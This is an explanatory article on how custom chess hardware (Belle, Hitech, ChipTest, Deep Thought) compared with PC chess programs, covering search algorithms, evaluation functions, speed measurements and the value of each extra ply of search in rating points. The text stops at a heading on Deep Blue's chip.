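# Custom chess machines and PC chess programs: what special hardware gained and how long the lead lasted

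## How do chess computers choose a move, and what makes one custom-built?

A custom chess machine uses circuits designed only for chess to do much of the work of finding a move. A PC chess program runs on an ordinary personal computer, whose general-purpose processor does all of that work. From the late 1970s to 1997, the strongest chess computers were mostly custom machines or programs on supercomputers. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, which reached the level of a national master in the early 1980s. Hitech and Deep Thought followed at Carnegie Mellon University, and in May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match. Commercial PC programs, including Fritz, Junior and Rybka, reached comparable strength within about a decade of that match.

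Custom chess machines and PC chess programs differ more in hardware than in method. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, traced both to a scheme that Shannon (1950) laid out, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, for the first general-purpose computers. A move generator lists the moves available in a position. An evaluation function scores a position without looking further ahead. A search routine uses both to play out moves and replies in memory, score the positions at the end of each line, and work back from those scores to the best first move.

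### One small tree, worked by hand

Suppose White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each, as in a tree that Shannon drew. The nine scores below are invented, but they lead to the same three results as his. Each score is White's advantage in pawns, so White prefers high scores and Black prefers low ones.

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After the second | After the third | Lowest |
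|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +3 | +5 | −7 |
| C | +6 | −6 | +8 | −6 |

Under the minimax rule, each side picks the move that is best for itself. Black would answer A with the reply worth +1, B with the one worth −7 and C with the one worth −6. White plays A because it has the highest of these three minimums. Chess programmers call one move by one player a ply, so this tree is two plies deep. In a deeper tree, the program works back from the last ply to the first, taking the minimum on Black's plies and the maximum on White's.

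Alpha-beta search arrives at the same move with less work. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White at least +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or less whatever the other two replies are worth. That makes B worse than A, and the program skips the rest. The first reply to C scores +6, which leaves open whether C is better than A, but the second scores −6 and rules C out. The program has scored six positions instead of nine. The search still counts as full-width because it considers every legal move down to the set depth, even though it drops some moves as soon as it finds one good answer to them.

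How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order of the moves. Had the program met the −6 first, it would have scored five positions. Had it taken White's moves in the order B, C, A, it would have scored all nine. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the best case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975. With W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, plain minimax scores W^D final positions, and alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores

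W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For the small tree this is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess, with about 35 moves in a typical position, an eight-ply search falls from about 2.25 trillion final positions to about 3 million.

The −7 in the table may come from stopping the count in the middle of an exchange. Suppose Black's first reply to B captures White's queen, and White can capture Black's queen on the next ply. Shannon used an exchange of queens to argue that an evaluation function works only in quiet positions. A quiescence search therefore continues past the set depth, usually considering only captures. At each step the side to move may accept the current score or make a capture. Here White takes the queen, worth nine points, and the score rises from −7 to +2. If the other eight positions are quiet, the lowest score after B is now +2, higher than the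 +1 after A, so White should play B after all.

This extra search takes little computation for the playing strength it adds. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that looked four plies deeper. Four more plies can multiply the number of positions by up to a thousand, while quiescence search multiplies it by two to four. A program usually spends at least half its time in quiescence search, so a chess circuit must generate captures quickly to be of much use.

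A program can still suffer from the horizon effect, in which it makes delaying moves that push a loss beyond the last ply it searches, then scores the position as if it had avoided the loss. Marsland shows a position in which an eight-ply search might give up four pawns, one after another, to delay losing a queen. One remedy is to use search extensions, which search more deeply along lines that look forcing or critical.

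### Scores, memory and depth

Shannon's example of an evaluation function comes down to a weighted sum of three differences, each of them White's figure minus Black's:

score = material − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × mobility.

Material is measured in pawns. A knight or bishop is worth three, a rook five and a queen nine, while the king is worth 200, so that its loss outweighs everything else on the board. Weak pawns are doubled, isolated or backward pawns, and mobility is the number of legal moves a side has. If White is a knight up and two pawns down, has one more doubled pawn than Black and has eight more legal moves, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.8 = +1.3. Shannon called the weights for weak pawns (0.5) and mobility (0.1) rough estimates. Later functions had many more terms. Deep Thought had about 120 adjustable parameters, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and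 colleagues, 1990). In software, every added term takes time to compute, so a program that evaluates each position in more detail generally examines fewer positions.

Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. For example, if Black answers White's first move by bringing a knight to f6, White can advance pawns to d4 and c4 in either order and reach the same position. A transposition table stores positions the program has already searched so that it need not search them again. Each entry holds the score, the depth of the search that produced it, whether the score is exact or only a limit, and the best move found. To find an entry quickly, the program assigns a fixed random number to every combination of piece and square (12 kinds of piece times 64 squares) and combines the numbers for the pieces on the board into a single index. A move changes only a few of these numbers, so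 updating the index takes almost no time.

The stored move matters as much as the stored score. Most programs search to one ply, then two, then three, and so on, trying the stored move first at each new depth. This order brings alpha-beta closer to its best case. According to Marsland, early experimenters were surprised to find that this repeated search often took less time than searching straight to the final depth.

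All these devices act on one quantity, the effective branching factor, the factor by which the work grows when the search goes one ply deeper. If b is that factor and d the depth in plies, then

positions = b^d, and so d = log(positions) / log(b).

If each extra ply multiplies the work by b, ten times the speed adds 1/log₁₀(b) plies. That is about 1.3 plies when b is 6 and about 2.1 when b is 3. Hsu and colleagues put b at 38 for plain minimax and 6 with alpha-beta. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* also gives about 6 for alpha-beta alone, and reports that later methods brought it below 2. One of these is null-move pruning, which stops searching a line when the side to move would still stand well enough after passing its turn.

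By rough arithmetic, software that lowers the branching factor can add as much depth as a much faster computer. If two programs each search 30 million positions per move, one with a branching factor of 6 reaches 9.6 plies and one with a factor of 3 reaches 15.7. The first program would need a computer about 50,000 times faster to reach the same depth. The two depths are not quite equivalent, though, because a program usually gets its factor down to 3 by searching some lines to less than the full depth.

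A case from 1983 shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the supercomputer program Cray Blitz with Albert Gower, described it years later in *How fast was the Cray?*, posting as bob on a computer-chess forum. Cray Blitz then searched 20,000 positions per second and Belle 160,000, yet both reached about eight plies. At three minutes a move, these speeds imply an effective branching factor of about 6.6 for Cray Blitz and 8.6 for Belle. Hyatt blamed limitations in Belle's hardware, which, for example, did not try the transposition table's move first. The branching factors are only approximate, because Hyatt was a competitor writing from memory and elsewhere put his own 1983 speed at only about 10,000. Even so, searching eight times as many positions per second evidently does not always mean searching deeper.

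### Ratings

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the score between the players. In the form that Regan gives, a player rated x points above an opponent should score, per game,

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 200 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, which means 7.6 points from ten games. In human chess 2200 is the usual mark of a master, and 2500 is the rating required of a grandmaster. Ratings from the US Chess Federation (USCF), from the international federation FIDE and from computer lists such as that of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) are different scales, since each rests on games within its own group of players. The USCF and FIDE scales have drifted apart, and games between computers alone do not tie a computer list to human ratings at all.

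Hsu and colleagues recount that programmers in the 1970s noticed that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points, and began looking urgently for faster computers. At that rate, with a branching factor of 6, a tenfold gain in speed would be worth about 260 points, which is a strong argument for building a special machine if the rate holds. Thompson found a steady 200 points per ply when he played versions of Belle against each other at different depths, but Regan notes that a follow-up experiment with Condon found smaller gains beyond seven plies.

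### Three ways to get speed

One approach was to borrow the fastest general-purpose computer available. Cray Blitz ran on Cray Research supercomputers and won the world computer chess championships of 1983 and 1986. None of the hardware was designed for chess, but the program had to be extensively adapted to it. Harry Nelson, a programmer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), joined the team to do this. By LLNL's account, he found that the program played better than the one the laboratory had been running but was slower, and he then optimized it routine by routine. Newer Crays made it faster still. Hyatt and Nelson (1990) reported about 200,000 positions per second in *Chess and supercomputers*, and Hyatt later gave a figure of about 500,000 on the Cray C90 in a newsgroup post signed "Bob".

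PC programs had no such hardware. They ran on whatever processor the customer owned, and became faster when the customer bought a new computer. Hsu reports that in tests in early 1997, one of Deep Blue's chips, slowed by a hardware bug to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed, searched about as fast as the fastest commercial program on a PC with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. This works out to between 140,000 and 350,000 positions per second for the PC.

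The remaining way was to build chess into the circuits. Shannon had written that a chess computer would ideally have a "chess organ" in place of its arithmetic unit, which would make it much faster, but that the cost seemed to rule this out. By 1980 Belle had circuits for generating moves and scoring positions, and it examined 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

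Custom hardware gains speed by doing at once what a processor does in sequence. In Shannon's routine for a bishop, the computer checks the next square on a diagonal. If the square is empty, it lists the move and steps on. If it meets a piece or the edge of the board, it starts on the next diagonal. A controlling routine repeats this kind of work for every piece. A hardware move generator of the type that Belle introduced and Deep Blue inherited has a small circuit for each of the 64 squares. All the pieces of the side to move send out attack signals together, and the signals pass through empty squares until they reach a piece. Further circuits pick out the most valuable piece under attack, and a second round of signals finds the least valuable piece that can capture it. The generator has in effect worked out all the moves to deliver one. Hsu remarks that this would be unacceptable in software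 but takes no extra time in hardware. The generator also delivers captures in an order that suits alpha-beta search.

While one part of a Deep Blue chip looked for a move, another checked whether the position needed a score and began to compute it. The chip took about ten clock cycles for an average position, and Hsu estimated that the same computation would take a general-purpose computer up to 40,000 instructions. At the speeds above, the Pentium Pro had roughly 500 to 1,300 clock cycles for each position, so the PC program must have been computing much less about each one. Hsu's estimate therefore doesn't measure the PC's handicap, and a count of positions per second doesn't show how much less the PC program computed for each position.

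Circuits are also hard to change, and a rushed design may leave out some of the rules of chess. When Hsu and his fellow students built ChipTest, the forerunner of Deep Thought, they had seven weeks before a tournament, so their search circuits ignored castling and the repetition of positions. A workstation searched the early plies with those rules included, and the circuits searched the later ones. This division loses little speed because most positions in a search tree are near the end of the search. With a branching factor of 6, about five in every six are on the last ply.

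The speeds in the table come mostly from people who built the players or competed against them. The PC figure is calculated from Hsu's percentages.

| Date | Player | Builder | Hardware | Positions per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Belle | Thompson and Condon, Bell Laboratories | Chess circuits | 160,000 | Computer History Museum |
| 1983 | Cray Blitz | Hyatt, Gower and Nelson | Cray X-MP supercomputer | 20,000 | bob |
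| 1986 | Cray Blitz | Hyatt, Gower and Nelson | Cray X-MP with four processors | 100,000 | Hsu and colleagues |
| 1986 | Hitech | Hans Berliner and Carl Ebeling, Carnegie Mellon | Chess circuits, with one move-generator chip per square | 120,000 | Hsu and colleagues |
| 1987 | ChipTest | Hsu, Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk, Carnegie Mellon | Single-chip move generator and a workstation | 400,000–500,000 | Hsu and colleagues |
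| 1988 | Deep Thought | The ChipTest team | Two chess processors and a workstation | 750,000 | Hsu and colleagues |
| 1990 | Cray Blitz | Hyatt, Gower and Nelson | Cray supercomputer | 200,000 | Hyatt and Nelson |
| 1997 | Fastest commercial PC program | Not named | PC with a 180 MHz Pentium Pro | 140,000–350,000 | Hsu |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | IBM | 480 chess chips and 30 general-purpose processors | 200 million | Hsu |

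## How did Belle and Hitech put chess into circuits?

Belle began as Thompson's chess program, which ran on a PDP-11 minicomputer and examined a few hundred positions per second. According to the Computer History Museum, he and Condon set out to build a custom machine in 1977. Their first hardware only generated moves, and software did the rest. Condon later said in *Interview with Joseph H. Condon* that this first machine did not greatly improve the program's play.

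This may be partly a matter of arithmetic. If a program spends half its time generating moves, a generator that took no time would only double its speed, because scoring and searching would run as slowly as before. Communication between the program and the circuit also took time. Unix, the Bell Laboratories operating system, normally handles a program's access to devices so that one faulty program can't crash the whole computer. Condon recalled that going through Unix took too many extra cycles, so the chess program bypassed it and drove the hardware directly.

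A second machine, in 1978, did more of the work in circuits and examined several thousand positions per second. The third, complete by 1980, examined about 160,000 per second. It had three custom boards for generating moves, four for scoring positions and a megabyte of memory for the transposition table, all coordinated by a small general-purpose computer, an LSI-11. It was several hundred times as fast as the original software, enough to search between three and four plies deeper at a branching factor of 6. *Belle Chess Hardware* (Condon and Thompson, 1988; first published in 1982) identifies speed as the advantage the hardware gave.

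### Finding a move in two rounds

A position with only seven pieces is enough to follow the two rounds of signals in Belle's move generator, in the steps that Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, sets out for Deep Blue's version. White, to move, has a king on g1, a rook on e1, a knight on f3 and a pawn on d4. Black has a king on g8, a queen on c5 and a knight on e5. (The letter gives the column, counted from White's left, and the number gives the row.)

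1. Every white piece sends signals along the lines on which it attacks. The rook's signal passes through the empty squares e2, e3 and e4 and reaches the knight on e5. The pawn's signals reach c5 and e5, and the white knight's reach e5 and several empty squares. Each of these target squares puts out a priority that depends on what stands there: highest for a queen, then rook, bishop, knight and pawn, and lowest for an empty square. A network of circuits compares the priorities and selects the queen on c5.
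2. The circuit on c5 now sends signals back in every direction from which a piece could capture on it. Any square whose piece could make the capture puts out a priority, and this time the pawn ranks highest. Only the pawn on d4 qualifies, so the move is pawn takes queen.
3. When the search has finished with that move, the machine sets a bit that disables d4 as an attacker of c5. No other piece attacks c5, so it sets a second bit that disables c5 as a victim.
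4. The next round of signals selects the knight on e5, and its attackers come out one at a time: pawn, knight, rook. The empty squares come last, and they supply the moves that capture nothing.

If two squares tie, the machine picks the one that comes first in a fixed order. Ordering captures this way is a crude method of guessing the best move, but it works well for alpha-beta search because a pawn taking a queen very often refutes the previous move.

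One of the captures above is illegal, because the pawn on d4 stands between Black's queen and White's king, and taking the knight on e5 would expose the king. The generator still produces the move. The machine detects the error one ply later, when Black's pieces send out their signals and one reaches the white king. The search then discards the move. This takes less work than testing every move in advance, since the machine has to send out those signals anyway.

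A search follows one move several plies down before it comes back to try the next, so it must store a separate set of disabling bits for every ply it has started but not finished. Belle kept them on a stack, with two bits for each square, or 128 for each ply. Hsu thought such a stack would need at least 64 levels. In Deep Thought's one-chip version of the generator, he saved the space by recomputing the bits from the last move searched.

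Tiny Tapeout's *Chess* describes a hobbyist's re-creation of Belle's move generator that needs only eight commands. Belle handled all 64 squares in a single cycle, but the hobby chip is too small to do so.

### Scoring positions and running the search

Belle used four circuit boards to evaluate positions and three others to handle moves. Circuits can compute many terms of an evaluation function at the same time and add up the results, so a new term takes more chips and board space but, unlike in software, adds little time. However, the wiring largely fixes what the boards can measure.

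The search ran as microcode, a low-level program that directly controlled the circuits and coordinated the circuit boards. It repeated the same short loop for every position. It took the next move from the generator, updated the position, looked in the transposition table and, at the set depth, read a score from the evaluation boards. It then compared the score with what each side could already guarantee itself, and either abandoned the position or went on to the next move. A quiescence search fitted easily into this loop because the generator produced captures first and the microcode could stop when it reached moves to empty squares.

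The fixed order also made Belle's search somewhat less efficient than a good software search, because Belle did not try the transposition table's move first. Its speed more than made up for this.

Belle won the world computer championship in 1980 and beat Cray Blitz at the North American championship of 1982. According to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995), Belle became the first computer to play at the level of a US national master that year, searching about eight plies in the middlegame, and won a prize for it. *Chess and Informatics* instead gives the first master rating to Cray Blitz in 1981, with Belle soon after. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988) puts Belle's peak rating at 2203, three points above the usual threshold for a master. Thompson later guessed that it was about 2300, and said he had never worked to raise the rating, for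 example by studying opponents and preparing traps for them.

### What was an extra ply worth?

Thompson ran two experiments in which versions of Belle played each other. The versions differed only in how many plies they searched, so any difference in results had to come from depth or chance. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes both experiments. In the first, versions searching three to eight plies played 100 games, 20 between each pair one ply apart. The three-ply version scored only 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of about 240 rating points. The average gap between versions one ply apart was 246 points. In the second experiment, which Thompson ran with Condon, every version from four to nine plies played 20 games against every other, for 300 games in all. The average gain fell to 217 points per ply.

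These results supported the programmers' earlier rule of about 200 points per ply. Builders of faster machines often stated the rule as about 100 points per doubling of speed, which agrees only roughly with the first version. If one more ply takes six times the work, it requires about 2.6 doublings, so 200 points per ply equals about 77 points per doubling, and 246 points per ply equals about 95.

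The second experiment also raised a doubt about the value of building faster machines. The gains seemed to shrink as the search went deeper, and if they kept shrinking, a machine ten or a hundred times faster than Belle might play little better. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane put the start of this decline beyond eight plies, while Heinz saw slight hints of it from six. Condon and Thompson wrote that ratings at the greater depths grew more slowly than predicted, and left the major conclusions to the reader.

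Their caution was justified, because 20 games say very little. Heinz gives the standard error of a match score as

√(w(1 − w)/n),

where w is the share of the points won and n the number of games. In the first experiment, the five-ply version scored 14.5 out of 20 against the four-ply version, so w is 0.725 and the standard error is 0.10. The 95 percent range then runs from 0.53 to 0.92, which means that the true gap could have been anything from about 20 to about 430 rating points. With errors of this size, a flattening curve and a straight line both fit the results. Heinz concluded that none of the self-play experiments published before his own could establish the size of the gains, and estimated that at least 1,000 games per match were necessary. His collection includes the following:

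| Year | Program | Plies | Games per match | Average gain per ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3–8 | 20 | 246 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4–9 | 20 | 217 |
| 1990 | Hitech | 4–9 | 16 | 195 |
| 1990 | Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge | 4–9 | 16 | 232 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 | 80 | about 200 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6 | 5–12 | 1,050–3,000 | 126 |

The faster machines of the 1980s played against people, which gave a different kind of evidence. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane reported that the flattening did not happen with these machines. Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Hitech, played well above the strength that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. The three researchers suggested several possible reasons. Belle's design may not have suited deeper searches. The later programs searched some lines much more deeply than others, which had not worked well on the slow computers of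 Belle's day. Deep searches may also need different knowledge in the evaluation function.

Under all three conjectures, the new machines differed from Belle in more than speed. Their results show that playing strength kept rising as machines got faster, but because of those other differences they don't isolate the value of an extra ply. Heinz's own experiment comes closer. He played 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a commercial PC program, whose search depths differed by one ply. Six plies against five gave a lead of 159 points, nine against eight gave 118, and twelve against eleven gave 84. With 95 percent confidence, the gains from nine to twelve plies were smaller than those at the lower depths. Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels and found stronger evidence for shrinking gains than Heinz had reported.

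The gain shrank mostly because more games were drawn. The deeper version of Fritz lost about 11 percent of its games at every depth, but its wins fell from 56 to 36 percent while draws rose from 31 to 52 percent. So the flattening Thompson saw was probably real, though he had too few games to prove it. It was also gradual, and the 84 points gained from the twelfth ply were still a good reason to build a faster machine.

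The number of positions at which the gains flatten also varies between programs. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) reports a similar test of Stockfish 8, a much later PC program. Doubling its search from about 4,300 to 8,500 positions per move added 335 rating points, while the doubling that took it to 17.5 million added only 14. Belle examined more positions than that, about 29 million in a three-minute move, yet it was still gaining steadily from searching deeper. At 17.5 million positions, Stockfish was already rated about 3,300, on a scale drawn from games between computers, and had far less left to gain.

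### Hitech: a chip for every square

Hitech, which was playing in tournaments by 1985, extended Belle's idea of a circuit for each square by giving each square a whole chip. Carl Ebeling designed the hardware as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, and Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, led the project and supplied most of the chess knowledge. Each of the 64 chips worked out the moves to its own square. According to Don Beal's review of Ebeling's *All the Right Moves* (1987), this was possible because each chip kept its own record of everything elsewhere on the board that was relevant to its square. When a piece moved, the chips updated their records at the same time. Much of the circuitry was for putting the moves in a good order.

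Hitech's evaluation was the more unusual part of its design. Belle's boards applied much the same tests to every position, whereas Hitech had hardware pattern recognisers, circuits that each tracked and scored a feature of the position, such as the pawn structure. Before each search, a program called the oracle analysed the position on the board, selected the patterns that mattered and their weights, and loaded them into the recognisers. For instance, the king should usually come to the centre in an endgame but stay behind its pawns while the queens are still on the board. The oracle could load the preference that suited the position, so the circuits did not need to detect which case applied.

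This division let Hitech use knowledge that would have been far too slow to apply throughout the search. Hitech examined 120,000 positions per second, or about 22 million in a three-minute move. A one-second analysis would take less than one percent of that time if the oracle ran it once, but about 250 days if it ran at every position. The recognisers had to score a position in a single machine cycle, so Ebeling kept their tests simple and had many of them update a running score as individual squares changed.

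One weakness of the method is that the oracle examines only the position at the start of the search. If the search reaches a line in which the queens are exchanged, the recognisers still score the king as though the queens were there. Beal reports that such mismatches occurred, but were rare or minor enough to accept.

### Getting stronger at the same speed

Hitech's US rating was 2233 in October 1985, already above Belle's peak. It reached 2301 that December, 2359 in July 1986 and, by Berliner's estimate, 2405 in July 1988. Berliner attributed the later progress to better knowledge and better searching, and explicitly ruled out speed. Berliner (1987) had already attributed the machine's success mainly to the structure of its pattern recognisers. His colleague Murray Campbell added a method of extending the search when one move seemed much better than its alternatives.

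The team rebuilt Hitech's pattern recognisers and had the new ones working by August 1987. Berliner said the change improved the play but took about a year. The number of positions searched per second stayed roughly constant, though published figures vary. Hsu and his colleagues gave 120,000 for 1986, Time's *In Chicago* (1988) gave "as many as" 160,000, and the Computer History Museum's *Hitech chess machine* gives 200,000. These may be averages and peaks, or different ways of counting. Even if the machine did become two thirds faster over the period, Thompson's results suggest that the extra speed would explain about 60 to 70 points of its 172-point rise.

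Ratings from human tournaments are also an unreliable measure of a machine's strength. Berliner admitted that much of Hitech's rise to 2359 came from opponents who threw away winning positions through careless play. But by 1988 about a third of players used their right to refuse a game against a computer, and about four fifths of the others seemed well prepared. Some had studied every Hitech game they could find. Hitech's early ratings were therefore probably too high, and it probably improved more afterwards than its ratings show.

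Ebeling tried to measure the value of chess knowledge in terms of speed. According to Beal, he credited knowledge of pawn structure with 150 rating points and other chess knowledge with 200, and the Hitech team estimated that the same gain would otherwise have taken a machine about 128 times faster. That estimate puts a low value on speed, since a factor of 128 is seven doublings and each would add only 50 points, about half the usual rule. If each extra ply adds 200 points and takes six times the work, the same gain would take a machine about 23 times faster. That is still well beyond the fivefold speedup that the team thought it could get from a modest redesign and newer components, so Ebeling had good reason to think that Hitech had more to gain from knowledge than from speed.

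The 1990 self-play matches in the table seem to support the same conclusion. Lotech gained more from each extra ply than Hitech did, perhaps because Hitech's knowledge already supplied some of what a deeper search would find. But each match had only 16 games, so the 37-point difference could easily be chance.

### Hitech against people

Hitech played tournaments by telephone. At the National Open near Chicago in 1988, it was the 22nd-ranked player in a field of about 700. The machine, a metal rack of protruding circuit boards, stayed in a laboratory in Pittsburgh while Berliner followed its search on a laptop. Its best result came that July at the Pennsylvania state championship, where it scored 4.5 out of 5 in a field that included eight masters. In the last round it had to beat Ed Formanek, an international master rated 2485 who needed only a draw, and it won a long endgame. The result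 took its rating past 2400, the level of a senior master, which no computer had reached before.

In the same year Hitech beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker 3.5–0.5 in a match. Denker's title made the win sound more impressive than it was, because he was in his seventies, far past his best, and rated about 2300. Hitech's rating of 2405 predicted a score of about 2.6 out of 4 against him, so it did roughly one point better than expected. The Computer History Museum's *Embedding Software in Hardware* lists the match among the results that stunned the chess world.

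In 48 US-rated games from August 1987, Hitech won all 15 against players below master level and scored 14.5 out of 21 against masters, 3 out of 4 against senior masters, and 1 out of 8 against players in the country's top 50. Berliner thought it did poorly against the top group because players rated above 2500 could still see further ahead, and a machine was likely to remain inferior to opponents it could not outsearch. He noted that new single-chip hardware could already run six times as fast as Hitech.

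## How did Deep Thought and Deep Blue work?

Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student in Berliner's department, developed the single-chip hardware that Berliner mentioned. In 1985 the Hitech team asked Hsu to help with its evaluation circuits. Hsu recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that he reread the description of Belle and realised that a move generator like Belle's could fit on one chip, where Hitech used 64. Berliner was not interested, so Hsu built the chip as his own project.

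The main saving came from recomputing Belle's disabling bits, which took about 20 transistors per square, while a stack to store them would have taken thousands. The finished chip had about 36,000 transistors on a square roughly 7 mm across and produced up to two million moves per second, according to Hsu (1987), *A two-million moves/s CMOS single-chip chess move generator*. That was ten times the speed of Hitech's array. Hsu gave himself six months to design the chip because he believed that Thompson and Condon had built all of Belle in that time. He then waited four more months for the first working copies.

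A fast move generator did little by itself, as Condon had found with Belle's first hardware. Thomas Anantharaman, a fellow student, took a simple chess program he had written and replaced its move-generating routine with the chip. The program reached 50,000 positions per second, a small fraction of what the chip could supply, because a workstation still did everything else. ChipTest played in the 1986 North American championship at about that speed and scored 50 percent. By the 1987 championship, Hsu had finished the microcode that let the hardware search the last plies without the workstation. ChipTest now examined 400,000 to 500,000 positions per second, and it won every game, including one against Cray Blitz.

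### Searching deeper when only one move is good

ChipTest also used a new search method, the singular extension, in which the program searches more deeply wherever one move is much better than all the alternatives. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* traces the idea to a game between two other programs, Bebe and Lachex, at the 1986 tournament. They played a long line in which each side had only one good move at every turn. Neither program foresaw where the line would end, and Bebe turned out to be in a losing position.

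The program has to run a test to find these moves. Suppose a move scores +0.5 and the program requires a margin of one pawn. It searches every other move to a smaller depth and checks only whether any of them reaches −0.5. If none does, the first move is singular, and the program searches it again to a greater depth. The test takes less computation than a normal search because it is shallower and needs only a yes or no for each move.

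Singular extensions help the machine foresee losses such as that of a trapped bishop. Hsu and colleagues explained in 1990 that the defender usually has fewer good replies at each turn, until only one remains and then the bishop is lost. A search of fixed depth may stop just before the loss, but singular extensions make the search deeper as the replies run out. In one game, the machine startled a master by announcing mate within 19 moves.

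There is also a theoretical argument for singular extensions. Günther Schrüfer studied a simplified game in which every final position is either a win or a loss. He proved that deep searches can give worse results than shallow ones if the values of too many positions depend on a single move. To avoid this, the share of such positions off the main line must stay below one divided by the number of available moves, which is less than 3 percent when there are 36 moves. Anantharaman took this to mean that brute-force search spends too little effort on critical lines, a fault that singular extensions are meant to correct.

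Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) argued that this technique, more than speed, explained ChipTest's 1987 title. One tournament can't show which mattered more, because ChipTest gained the new search and the extra speed together. It was eight to ten times as fast as it had been the year before and, as Hsu remembered it, at least two or three times as fast as its closest competitor.

### Deep Thought

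Deep Thought first played in 1988. It had 250 chips on a single board, including two chess processors, and a workstation managed them. The processors were barely faster than ChipTest's in raw speed, but better control of the search made them about 30 percent more efficient. The evaluation circuits scored the placement of the pieces, the pawn structure, passed pawns (those that no enemy pawn can stop) and the arrangement of rooks and pawns on each file (a column of the board).

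The team used 900 master games to set most of the 120 or so weights automatically. They assumed that the position after a master's move was usually better than the positions he could have reached with other moves. For each such pair of positions,

score(chosen) − score(rejected) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ,

where each w is a weight and each Δ is the difference in one feature between the two positions. A program by Andreas Nowatzyk found the weights that best fitted the assumed differences in all the pairs at once. This took a few days, whereas adjusting one weight at a time and searching all the games again would have taken years. The team judged the result about as good as the hand-tuned evaluations in Hitech and Cray Blitz. They thought that the top commercial chess computers, which embodied many years of work, still had better ones.

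Deep Thought therefore relied more on speed and selective search than on knowledge, and this was enough to beat strong players. In November 1988, in Long Beach, California, it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament when it defeated Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. It scored 6.5 out of 8 and tied for first place with another grandmaster, Anthony Miles. That year it also won the second Fredkin Intermediate Prize, for grandmaster-level play over 25 consecutive games, with a US rating above 2650.

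Those 25 games may slightly overstate the machine's strength, since the prize went to the first run of results that was good enough. By the summer of 1990 its official US rating was 2552. It had scored 50 percent in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86 percent in 14 against international masters, the next title down. It was clearly the strongest chess computer of its time. Marsland reports that it won the 1989 world computer championship convincingly despite several programming errors.

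In October 1989 an experimental six-processor version of Deep Thought played two exhibition games against Kasparov in New York. It examined more than two million positions per second, and Kasparov won easily. He was rated about 350 points higher, which gives an expected score of 88 percent under the Elo formula, so his win was expected, but the team was still disappointed with how their machine played. When Deep Thought played the former champion Anatoly Karpov the following February, defects in the experimental software forced the team to go back to two processors. The machine played well for 50 moves, then blundered in a drawn position and lost. The team believed that a stable six-processor version would have avoided the blunder.

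### How much speed would it take to beat Kasparov?

Hsu, Anantharaman and Murray Campbell had by then moved to IBM to build a faster machine. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues set out how much faster it needed to be. To the 350-point gap they added 200 points, because Kasparov had studied all of the computer's games and could play to its weaknesses. Then they applied the rule from Thompson's experiments, 200 points and six times the work for each extra ply:

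550 / 200 ≈ 3 plies, and 700,000 × 6³ ≈ 150 million positions per second.

The starting speed is that of the ordinary two-processor Deep Thought. In a bolder forecast in 1990, the team expected a machine that would examine a billion positions per second, about 1,300 times as many as Deep Thought. By the same rule, the extra speed would add four plies of search depth, or 800 points, and bring the machine's rating to about 3400, roughly 500 points above Kasparov's record. The team thought it might beat him as early as 1992.

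This estimate assumes that each extra ply adds 200 points. Heinz later measured an average gain of only 126 points per ply between versions of Fritz. At that rate, closing a 550-point gap would take 4.4 plies and about 1.7 billion positions per second. Hsu and his colleagues said that their figure held only if the gain per ply did not shrink.

Kasparov objected for a different reason: he thought the very best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses. He granted that a billion positions per second might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" There was a precedent in 1984, when the international master David Levy beat Cray Blitz 4–0, although Hsu considered the two comparable in strength. In a match, a player can find a weakness and exploit it in later games, which is harder in a tournament because opponents usually meet the machine only once. After the Kasparov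 matches, Hsu described Deep Thought in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* as a tournament grandmaster but not a match grandmaster.

IBM's next machine, Deep Thought 2, played from 1991 to 1995. It used the old move-generator chip in up to 24 processors and reached a rating close to 2600 on the international scale. It won two North American computer championships and beat the Danish national team 3–1. But its evaluation circuits could not recognise opposite-coloured bishops, where each side has one bishop and the two move on squares of different colours. Such endgames are often drawn even when one side is ahead. The team added a correction in software, which slowed the whole system and produced errors where the software search handed over to the hardware. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the team kept the correction despite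 these problems because the missing knowledge was important enough.

### Deep Blue's chip

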